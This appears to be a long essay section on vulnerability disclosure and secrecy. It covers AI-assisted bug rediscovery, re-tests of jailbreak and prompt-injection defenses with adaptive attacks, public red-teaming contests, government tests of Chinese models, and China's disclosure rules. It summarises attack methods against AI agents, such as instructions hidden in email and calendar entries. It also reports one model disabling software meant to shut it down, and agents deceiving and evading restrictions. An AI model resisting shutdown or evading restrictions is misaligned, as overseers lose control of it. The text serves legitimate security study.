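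Dave Aitel (2004), by contrast, argued in *Security & Obscurity* that hidden traps in a program's code achieve nothing, because a researcher who studies the program on his own computer controls it completely and can run it again as often as he likes. He conceded that web applications were one of the few exceptions, because researchers have to look for flaws in a program that runs on someone else's machine. In the same exchange, Swire gave software on someone else's system as a case where an attacker can't always keep trying.

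Attackers can learn from repeated attempts on a hosted AI model, because each query costs little and they can often tell from a refusal what to change next. But the developer sees every query and can block the account or change a filter overnight. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of working and a 1 in 20 chance of getting the account blocked. An attacker with one account has about a 4% chance of succeeding before being blocked, while one with 20 accounts has about a 54% chance. So blocking helps a lot against casual attackers but much less against anyone who can open accounts in bulk.

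The defense weakens further if one of those attackers posts a working prompt, because other people may then need only one attempt each. Since the same attack often works on many models, attackers can also make thousands of attempts on an open-weight model, where no developer is watching, and then try only their best prompts on the hosted one.

Swire treats surveillance differently from other defenses, because an intruder who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn where it is. An AI developer's logs work similarly. When a filter blocks a prompt, the attacker immediately learns where the filter is. A monitor that quietly records the prompt, and triggers a ban days later along with many others, reveals far less. But the attacker can keep working until the ban, so a developer wouldn't want to wait if the output could do serious harm.

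### Does finding flaws use them up?

The case for publishing flaws depends partly on whether fixing them makes attacks rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2004) doubted that it does. He argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, the bug can't cause an intrusion until an attacker also finds it or someone else discloses it. If there are so many bugs that attackers seldom find the same one, publishing it mainly gives them a bug they would not have had.

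Rescorla also looked for evidence that years of bug hunting had improved software, but wrote in *Paper announcement* that the data didn't let him rule out a constant rate of bug finding over long periods. Anderson read the same work as showing a slow decline, or possibly none after allowing for sampling bias. Both readings are compatible with the k/t formula. After 10,000 hours of testing, another 1,000 hours lowers the failure rate by only about 9%. A change that small is hard to see in noisy records, so the data can't show whether flaws are running out very slowly or not at all.

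Simon (2004), replying to Rescorla on the same mailing list, objected that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that researchers hadn't studied independent rediscovery enough to settle the question. Kurt Seifried (2004), in *Paper announcement*, objected that attackers have their own reasons to look for flaws and will keep looking whatever defenders decide.

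Whether secrecy protects a system depends largely on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run a mail program on their own computers, and a researcher finds a flaw in it. If she says nothing, there is some chance r that attackers find it anyway and can use it against all 1,000. If she reports it and the maker publishes a patch, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw, but they can use it only against hospitals that haven't yet installed the patch. If 100 hospitals are late, disclosure exposes fewer hospitals on average whenever r is above 10%. Silence would leave an expected 50 hospitals exposed at r = 5% and 500 at r = 50%, compared with 100 after disclosure.

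Anderson also mentions that the economists Arora, Telang and Xu reached a different conclusion from Rescorla's. They argued for either faster disclosure or more vendor liability, which would give vendors a reason to patch sooner. The calculation above assumes that vendors will release a patch, but without pressure they might not.

### What AI tools change

By 2026 both numbers in that calculation had become less favorable. In April, Jeremy Stanley told other open-source maintainers in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects were under a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Someone replied in the same discussion that while maintainers keep such a flaw secret and prepare a patch, another person may run the same tool and find it. If that person is honest, the project gets a duplicate report, and if not, it gets attacked before the patch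 is ready.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported in April. It let customers of an online store complete purchases for zero dollars. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Someone who handles such reports told him that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. A count of public advisories would include at most one for those eleven findings.

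Anand asks how many other people found the flaw and kept quiet. Eleven reports aren't enough to tell. One striking case also doesn't show how often rediscovery happens, since people seldom write about flaws that only they found. But the case makes a very low rediscovery rate harder to believe for flaws that current tools find easily. Subtle flaws in unusual software may still go years without a second finder.

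The Decoder reports a Linux case that makes the danger clearer. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

AI tools also help attackers after a patch comes out. Anand used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published changes to React, a widely used web framework. This used to take experienced people days. In the hospital example, an exploit that arrives half an hour after the patch might find 900 hospitals exposed instead of 100, and silence would then be better unless r was above 90%. So AI tools weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret, but they also make revealing it more harmful for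 users who patch slowly. Faster patching helps with both problems.

Secrecy only helps if the patches work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents flaws that had no public fix and scored them on exploiting and repairing each one. Repair scores were higher in two of the five software environments, and attack scores were higher in the other three. In a separate test of how well repairs lasted, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 intervals (about 18%) after the original one had stopped working. Some of those intervals came from unfinished work, and the researchers chose software they knew well, so this isn't the failure rate of patches in general. But it does suggest that finding a flaw doesn't guarantee its removal.

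### The case for withholding a jailbreak

AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than most software companies because a published jailbreak often has no patch and may keep working for months. In Anderson's model, making flaws easier to find helps both sides only because defenders remove the flaws they find. If they can't remove any, testing no longer lowers the failure rate, and secrecy slows attackers by a factor of λ without weakening the defense. Swire likewise allows that if defenders have patched every hole they can and one remains, describing it tells more attackers how to get in without improving the defense.

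Secret filters can also make an attack harder. Attackers who don't know exactly which words a filter looks for have to experiment, which leaves traces in the developer's logs, whereas if they knew the words they could rewrite a prompt once to get past it. Even a modest delay can help if it gives the developer time to notice the attack.

This argument is strongest for the exact text of a prompt that still produces dangerous output. It weakens as the prompt spreads, because the developer is then hiding it mainly from customers and researchers who might find a better defense. It also depends on the claim that nothing can be done. Even if nobody can fix the model, a hospital that learns its assistant obeys instructions hidden in email can require a clerk's approval before the assistant sends letters. Hiding the flaw would keep the hospital from taking that precaution.

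Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire treats disclosure's effects on security and competition as largely independent of each other. A company can have a good competitive reason to hide its filter design but no good security reason. If it presents the competitive reason as a security reason, customers will think they are safer than they are.

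### What a developer can justify keeping secret

Both models support keeping passwords and cryptographic keys secret, since publishing them would help no defender. There is also a good case for hiding the details of monitoring, such as which patterns trigger an alert, as long as attackers can't work them out from the system's responses. These details can stay secret even if an independent auditor is told how much the monitors miss.

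A short delay before publishing a flaw is justified while someone is preparing a fix. How short it should be depends on how quickly others find the same flaw. Suppose that about ten honest people find it in six weeks, as in Anand's case, and that there is one hostile finder for every ten honest ones. The chance that an attacker has found the flaw is then about 15% after one week and 88% after 90 days, the traditional limit for disclosure. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but a delay that made sense when most flaws had a single finder can be far too long when many people find the same flaw.

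Once the operator of a hosted model has fixed a vulnerability, it has little reason to keep delaying publication, since customers have nothing to install. It may still need to give other developers time to fix their models if the same attack works on them, and before publishing it should check that a reworded version of the attack doesn't get through.

Neither model gives much support for hiding the existence and number of flaws. Attackers already assume that a large language model has jailbreaks, and learning that its developer knows of forty doesn't help them write one. The number is more useful to customers, especially if the developer also says how long people searched and how many of the flaws it has fixed. However, the cash machine attacks show that people can learn where to look from news of a single flaw, so a developer may need to withhold the name of the affected component until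 it has a fix. A high count might also attract attackers, though they can usually test the product for themselves.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations, including major software vendors, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that restricting the model was a responsible step. But they object that Anthropic published the model's successes without its rate of false alarms, so outsiders couldn't judge how capable it was. They call for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. Details of individual flaws can help attackers, but Anthropic could have published the false alarm rate without helping anyone attack software such as Firefox.

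## Controlled tests of models and defenses with few reported flaws

In a controlled test, researchers decide who attacks a system, how long the attackers have and what they know about it. The researchers also record every successful attack, including those a company might have missed or its lawyers might have kept quiet. If a system with a clean record does badly in such a test, the record was clean because few people had searched properly or published what they found.

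### Image classifiers that hid the attackers' signal

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. To find such a change, attackers usually use the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would increase the classifier's error. They adjust the pixels, recalculate and repeat, sometimes thousands of times.

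By 2018 researchers had designed many defenses that seemed to withstand this method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine of them, all from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The papers claimed that the defenses would hold even if the attacker had the complete model. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Some of these cleaned up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Others altered pictures at random, so that the gradient kept changing, or processed them so many times that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

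This is a kind of obscurity inside a model. The designers had published how their defenses worked, but attackers had lost their usual way of finding the slightly altered pictures that the classifiers still mislabeled. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradient. If a cleaning step returned nearly the same picture, for example, they could calculate the gradient as if the step weren't there. They kept to each paper's limits on how much an attacker could change a picture. Under their attacks, six of the seven defenses labeled at most 9% of pictures correctly, and the seventh labeled 55% correctly.

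The other two defenses hid nothing. Their designers had trained the classifiers on altered pictures to label them correctly. One of these classifiers still labeled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and the new tests didn't contradict its designers' claims. That score is modest, but it is more trustworthy than the near-perfect scores of defenses that nobody had seriously tried to break.

The same paper lists five signs that a defense is hiding its gradient. One is that attackers without the model's weights do better than attackers who have them, even though extra information shouldn't make an attack harder. Other researchers then began to treat a defense with none of the five signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list doesn't cover every way of hiding a gradient, so a defense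 that passes may still be hiding its own.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Designers of defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection have often made a similar mistake by testing their work on fixed lists of old attacks, or on general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the 12 defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

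Against most of the 12 defenses, more than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The attack programs proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Two of the defenses try to keep a model focused on the user's request, by marking the text it should trust or by repeating the request after any outside text. The success rate against them was as low as 1% with a standard set of old attacks, but above 95% with adaptive attacks. For a third defense, MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on sample attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest rate for adaptive attacks was 71%, against PIGuard, a separate program that screens text for malicious instructions.

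Tests of MELON, another of the 12, give a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the model takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. An attack program succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about this method, and 95% of the time when given full details of the defense. Secrecy would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that worked without it.

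The team also tested one proprietary filter, Google's Model Armor. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against it and against each of two filters with public designs. One product is too few to show that secret filters are generally no better. The attack program also received the filters' confidence scores, which an operator could withhold. But the team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who often had less feedback than the programs. On a selection of cases that both attempted, the programs broke 69% and the people collectively broke all of them.

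These percentages don't predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defense could fail, not how much computing power that would take. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. A hospital is probably safer with a filter like PIGuard on its mail assistant, as long as nobody there takes the filter's original test results as proof that attacks won't work.

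### A month of attacks on anonymous agents

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight companies in Europe and North America. The contestants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, including some in health care and finance. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

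The organizers hid the models' names. On the open market, a famous product may attract more testers and therefore more reports, but here contestants couldn't choose their targets by reputation. Differences between the models are therefore better evidence than differences between their public records would be. There were real differences, with Anthropic's Claude models holding out best, but neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicted how well it resisted. (The figures aren't exact, since an automated judge scored most entries, and one model joined late, which may have made it look worse.)

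About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If a hospital's IT staff made ten attempts of average quality, they would have about a 70% chance of finding nothing, assuming the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance would be about 3%. A short trial in which no attack succeeds is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe. Prompt injection, the main danger for a mail assistant, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

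The organizers later picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most of the models broke the rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the contest. A model with no public reports of vulnerabilities can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks written for other models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped analyze a later contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models through prompt injection. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way around. A hospital buying an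 assistant should therefore expect a published attack on a well-defended assistant to work on a weaker one, even if nobody has reported any flaw in the weaker one.

### How long a break takes

Even if skilled testers can break every model, the time they need can show whether defenses are improving. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of test attackers, said the time rose from roughly 10 minutes to 7 hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) credits developers' investment in defenses, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than the models' greater intelligence. Scores on tests of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

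An improvement like this should reduce the number of public reports. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours a year looking for jailbreaks and publish all the ones they find. If each jailbreak took 10 minutes to find, they would publish 6,000 a year, but if each took 7 hours, they would publish about 143. The number of reports would fall by 98%, and in this case the drop would reflect a safer model.

The improvement is narrow, however. Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards for requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have focused much of their effort on the most dangerous subjects, so a hospital can't assume that its assistant protects patients' letters equally well. Protection also differs between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable,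 report finds* (2025).

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The models and probably the subjects differed from those in the 7-hour result, so the shorter time doesn't show that defenses had weakened. Still, six hours is less than a working day for a professional. Professionals may soon need less time, because UK AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces widely usable jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that measures its safety in expert hours will have to keep checking how much of that work can be automated.

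### American tests of Chinese models

Chinese law limits what researchers in China may publish about security flaws, so tests abroad are a useful check on Chinese models with few public reports. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

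In one hijacking test, agents based on a DeepSeek model tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own machines, so the results don't cover any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

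The US government had a stake in the outcome. The announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Independent confirmation would therefore be useful, though slanted wording alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 94% against 8%.

CAISI's later work is easier to trust because some of it favors a Chinese product. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave mixed marks to a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. Z.ai hadn't published any results of its own for hijacking or for safeguards against misuse. CAISI hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office and chose the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

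A tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect score. CAISI then used a program that kept developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking could change with other tasks or delivery methods. Still, GLM-5.2 was not unusually easy to hijack, even though Z.ai had said nothing about hijacking.

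GLM-5.2's safeguards were less impressive. The model refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws. Nobody needed a jailbreak to get this help, and a model that refuses nothing would have no jailbreaks to report.

The comparison with American models also depends on how people run the models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese ones without added filters, as a company using downloaded weights would normally run them. This is the right comparison for a hospital that plans to host the model itself, but one that plans to use Z.ai's own service would need a different test, and CAISI warns that the results there could differ.

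Other official tests from 2026 focus less on security flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mainly assesses how well a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI can carry out cyberattacks. The model's safeguards didn't block this work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that its capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading models. A less capable model may be less useful to criminals, but it isn't necessarily harder to hijack.

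### Insecure code and political prompts

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes unsafe code for some users. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a few words about who the code was for. Without those words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did.

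This result concerns the model's output, not attacks on the model. If a hospital installed code with such a flaw, any later report would probably be about the hospital's program rather than DeepSeek-R1, so it would not add to the flaws reported for the model.

CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of wording and collected 250 answers for each. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, and each answer is independent, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about three times in 100. With 121 combinations, three or four such gaps should appear even if the wording made no difference, so the Tibet case is weak evidence by itself. The pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects in China.

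An AI program judged most of the answers. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked. Random errors by this judge would tend to make differences between prompts look smaller rather than create them, but the political words might have influenced the judge as well as the model. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have accidentally taught it to associate these groups with negative behavior. It doesn't claim that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. CrowdStrike sells security products and has an interest in finding new dangers, but it published its method in enough detail for others to try something similar.

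The closest thing to a replication is a test that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. Instead of mentioning Tibet, it varied whether the user seemed to work for the US government, so it tested a related but different idea. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for the government user. The largest effect was in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for the government user than for a neutral one.

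The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one, so a buyer couldn't have ranked the models by nationality. Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and recommends that the government block Chinese models by default, but it acknowledges that it ran a single experiment and found no proof of deliberate sabotage.

### Testing from abroad with open weights

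An American or British laboratory can download a Chinese model's weights, test the model on its own computers and publish the results under its own country's laws, without asking the developer or the Chinese government. China's disclosure rules may keep a researcher in Beijing from describing a flaw, but a foreign researcher can still find it in an identical copy.

Open weights also make it easier to trace a problem to its source. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 without the filters of DeepSeek's app and could read the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, the model refused in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete solution. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals had to come from the weights. Someone who used only the app couldn't have told whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

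This matters because, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many developers in China withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Foreign researchers have filled part of the gap. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents based on Chinese models. It also reports that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, bypassed the safeguards of the later GLM-5.3 with fairly simple techniques.

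In October 2026, a Beijing group called Fangcun published an assessment of a DeepSeek model. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the assessment as unusual for a Chinese organization. Fangcun said it had used DeepSeek's public service and received no money or special access from the company. It found better safety controls than in earlier versions, but also cases in which the model disabled software meant to shut it down. These tests concern how the model behaves on its own more than how well it resists attackers. But they show that critical public reports can come from China, so attributing the lack of one about another model to censorship requires further evidence.

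Davies said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so a group testing an open-weight model will probably publish more breaks than a group that spends the same number of hours on a closed one. Part of that difference is a real weakness, because anyone who runs the weights can undo the model's refusal training and leave out any filters. But outsiders also have far more freedom to examine an open-weight model, so a closed model's shorter record of reported breaks may not mean better protection.

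### From a demonstrated flaw to an attack

Tests can show that a flaw exists and how much work it takes to use, but not how many people have used it. The contestants in 2025 made 1.8 million attempts in a month partly because Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. None of those successes was an attack in the sense used here, since the agents were working in simulated settings. Criminals choose targets by what they can steal and how likely they are to get caught, so they may ignore a model that anyone can break in 10 minutes and spend weeks on one that protects something valuable.

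Published tests also tend to show failures. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by about two to one. Zhang argues that researchers can publish an attack that works on one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work in many settings. Companies also rarely describe the protections they use, so the published record can make deployed systems look weaker than they are.

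This bias matters less for the contests and the CAISI evaluations, where the organizers reported results for every model they tested, including failed attacks. But the bias makes counting papers instead of public reports risky, since a model may have many papers about it simply because it is easy to study.

None of these researchers chose models for their low number of public reports, so there is no direct estimate of how many flaws a typical product with few reports contains. The re-tested defenses are the closest available evidence, since their designers had reported almost no failures, and most of these defenses did badly. GLM-5.2 is a partial exception. To learn whether anyone had already used a flaw that testers find, an operator would have to search its old logs, if it has kept them, for signs of the same method.

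## What happened to public reports when states restricted disclosure

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV), which took effect on 1 September. This was close to a natural experiment, because a country with many skilled security researchers changed its disclosure rules on a known date while people elsewhere kept looking for flaws in the same products under their old rules. Most of the evidence about what followed concerns ordinary software, because researchers were studying that at the time.

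### Two days to tell the ministry

Under the RMSV, a company that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology which version has the flaw, how the flaw works and how much harm it could do. The company will often not have a fix by then.

The rules don't require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry, but they limit what researchers may publish. A researcher has to wait until the maker offers a fix before publishing a flaw. If she wants it published earlier, she has to negotiate with the maker and leave publication to two ministries. She may not release code for exploiting the flaw or exaggerate its danger. She may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker, and during major national events she needs the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish.

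The RMSV partly resembles coordinated disclosure, but coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline. Google's researchers, for example, normally publish after 90 days even if the maker has done nothing. The RMSV has no such deadline, so a maker can keep a flaw out of public view by never fixing it, unless the ministries decide otherwise.

*Dragon Tails*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (Scott, Bracket et al., 2022), adds that the rules are vague. They don't define a "network product provider", specify how serious a flaw must be, or explain how they apply to multinational companies. A cautious researcher might therefore report nothing to anyone.

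The only known case of possible enforcement involved Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at Alibaba Cloud, privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a severe flaw that by some estimates affected 10% of digital systems. On 9 December he warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

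Alibaba's offense was not reporting the flaw to the ministry. The RMSV allows researchers to tell a foreign maker about a flaw, and even encourages it. The ministry may not have used the RMSV at all, since an anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that it had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. The flaw also became public within weeks. So the case doesn't show that the law suppressed a report, though it may have made other Chinese companies more careful about reporting flaws abroad.

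### Who Microsoft stopped thanking

When companies fix a flaw, they often publicly thank the person or organization that reported it. Scott and colleagues collected about 24,000 of these records from Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat, and worked out which country each credited organization was based in. They checked whether credits to Chinese organizations dropped when the reporting duty appeared in a draft law in July 2020, when the government published the RMSV in July 2021, and when the RMSV took effect in September 2021.

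They found no significant change at Apple or VMware. F5 had never credited a Chinese organization, so its records couldn't have shown a drop. At Red Hat, which distributes open source software, the Chinese share of credits had started to rise in August 2020.

Microsoft was the exception. Its credits to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level, although total credits were rising. Scott and colleagues estimated the size of the fall with a forecasting program developed by Google, which predicted Chinese credits from their earlier trend and from Microsoft's credits to everyone else. The program forecast 549 credits over the next 20 months, but Microsoft gave only 213, or 61% fewer (95% interval 37% to 86%).

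The forecast used only one predictor, but the program's developers recommend five to 20. Scott and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept. Still, a fall from 59 to 11 in one month is unlikely to be just random variation.

The Chinese share of Microsoft's credits stopped growing 14 months before the RMSV took effect. Chinese researchers might have reacted early to the draft law of July 2020. However, the ministry had already asked for comments on draft vulnerability rules in June 2019, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), and the share kept growing for another year.

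The breakdown by company points to a different cause:

| Organization credited by Microsoft | Before July 2020 | From July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All other Chinese organizations | 154 | 200 |
| Total | 1,090 | 230 |

(The last total is slightly higher than 213, perhaps because one record can credit several organizations.) Credits to the smaller organizations rose, which suggests that fear of a new law had not silenced Chinese researchers in general. Most of the drop came from one security company, Qihoo 360. On 5 June 2020 the US Department of Commerce had put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. Scott and colleagues think the listing explains most of the drop. Tencent's credits continued for a few months after July, and those of Baidu and Alibaba had stopped in early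 2019, so neither the listing nor the draft law explains those companies' declines well.

Microsoft also cut some of its bug bounties that year, but the second round of cuts came on 24 July, ten days after the monthly update in which Qihoo 360's credits collapsed. About 75% of Qihoo 360's recent findings had been flaws that let users gain more rights on a computer than they should have. Other researchers kept reporting such flaws, and Microsoft still paid well for them.

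The speed of the fall is harder to explain. If Qihoo 360 had stopped reporting in June, its credits should have fallen gradually over several months, because researchers often give a maker 30 to 90 days to fix a flaw. Many of the fixes in July must therefore have come from reports that Microsoft received before the sanctions. Stewart Scott, the lead author, made a similar point to SC Media about the draft law.

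Microsoft may instead have kept fixing the flaws that Qihoo 360 had already reported but stopped naming the company. Credits that named an individual, an organization of unknown nationality or nobody rose by about as much as the Chinese credits fell, and stayed high for about five months. Total credits then declined. This pattern suggests that at first only Qihoo 360's name disappeared from the public record, and that the number of reports fell later. If so, the 61% fall overstates how much information Microsoft lost, at least in the first few months.

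Red Hat's credits to Qihoo 360 fell from 115 before April 2017 to 22 afterward. This drop was also statistically significant, but Scott and colleagues found no law, sanction or other event to explain it. Qihoo 360 had earned almost 80% of Red Hat's Chinese credits before then, so a change of staff or policy at one company could have looked like a national trend. The Red Hat drop also slightly weakens the case that sanctions caused the drop at Microsoft, since it shows that Qihoo 360 had stopped reporting to an American company once before for unknown reasons. But the Microsoft drop came so soon after the sanctions that they remain the best explanation.

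The RMSV may still have done harm. The 20 months end in early 2022, about half a year after the law took effect, and many flaws that researchers found under it may not have been public yet. Scott told SC Media that it might be too early to see an effect. Given the study's results, a large and immediate fall in reports to these foreign companies is unlikely, but a slow one is still possible.

### The Chinese database that went quiet

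In *Sleight of hand* (2023), also for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso examined the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which China's national computer emergency team runs. One section covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as factory machines. CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in that section from 2018 to 2020, but ten in 2022.

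In The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary gave somewhat different figures of over 100 flaws a year before the change and six to ten afterward. He dated the drop to the summer and fall of 2021, when the government published the RMSV and put it into force. Even by these looser figures, the number of entries fell by at least 90%.

If Chinese researchers still found 200 industrial flaws in 2022, about as many as before, the ten entries would represent 5% of them, and an engineer who relied on the database might think the equipment had become 20 times safer. There is no direct evidence that researchers kept finding as many. But a whole profession seldom loses its skills in a few months, and the fall in entries was much steeper than sanctions on a few companies could easily explain.

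The ban on publishing before a fix probably doesn't fully explain the missing CNVD entries, because waiting for a patch should delay an entry rather than prevent it. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry often wasn't telling makers about the flaws, so the makers weren't patching them. One foreign company that sent its own flaws to the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports from the ministry about flaws others had found in its products, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. This is the account of a single unnamed company, but it fits the pattern.

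Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. The CNVD depends on voluntary reports and belongs to a different organization from the ministry's new database. The RMSV requires the ministry to share the reports it receives, but Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the agencies are competing for them.

They also compare the ten Chinese entries with 113 industrial flaws that they say the US agency CISA recorded as exploited in the same year. This comparison is much weaker. They cite CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which covers software of all kinds, but don't explain how they picked out the industrial flaws, so someone should recount the 113 before relying on it. Even if the number is right, CISA lists a flaw only if there is evidence that someone has used it, while the CNVD also publishes flaws that nobody is known to have used. Comparing the Chinese database with its own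 earlier years avoids both problems.

The ministry's new database publishes no flaws. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

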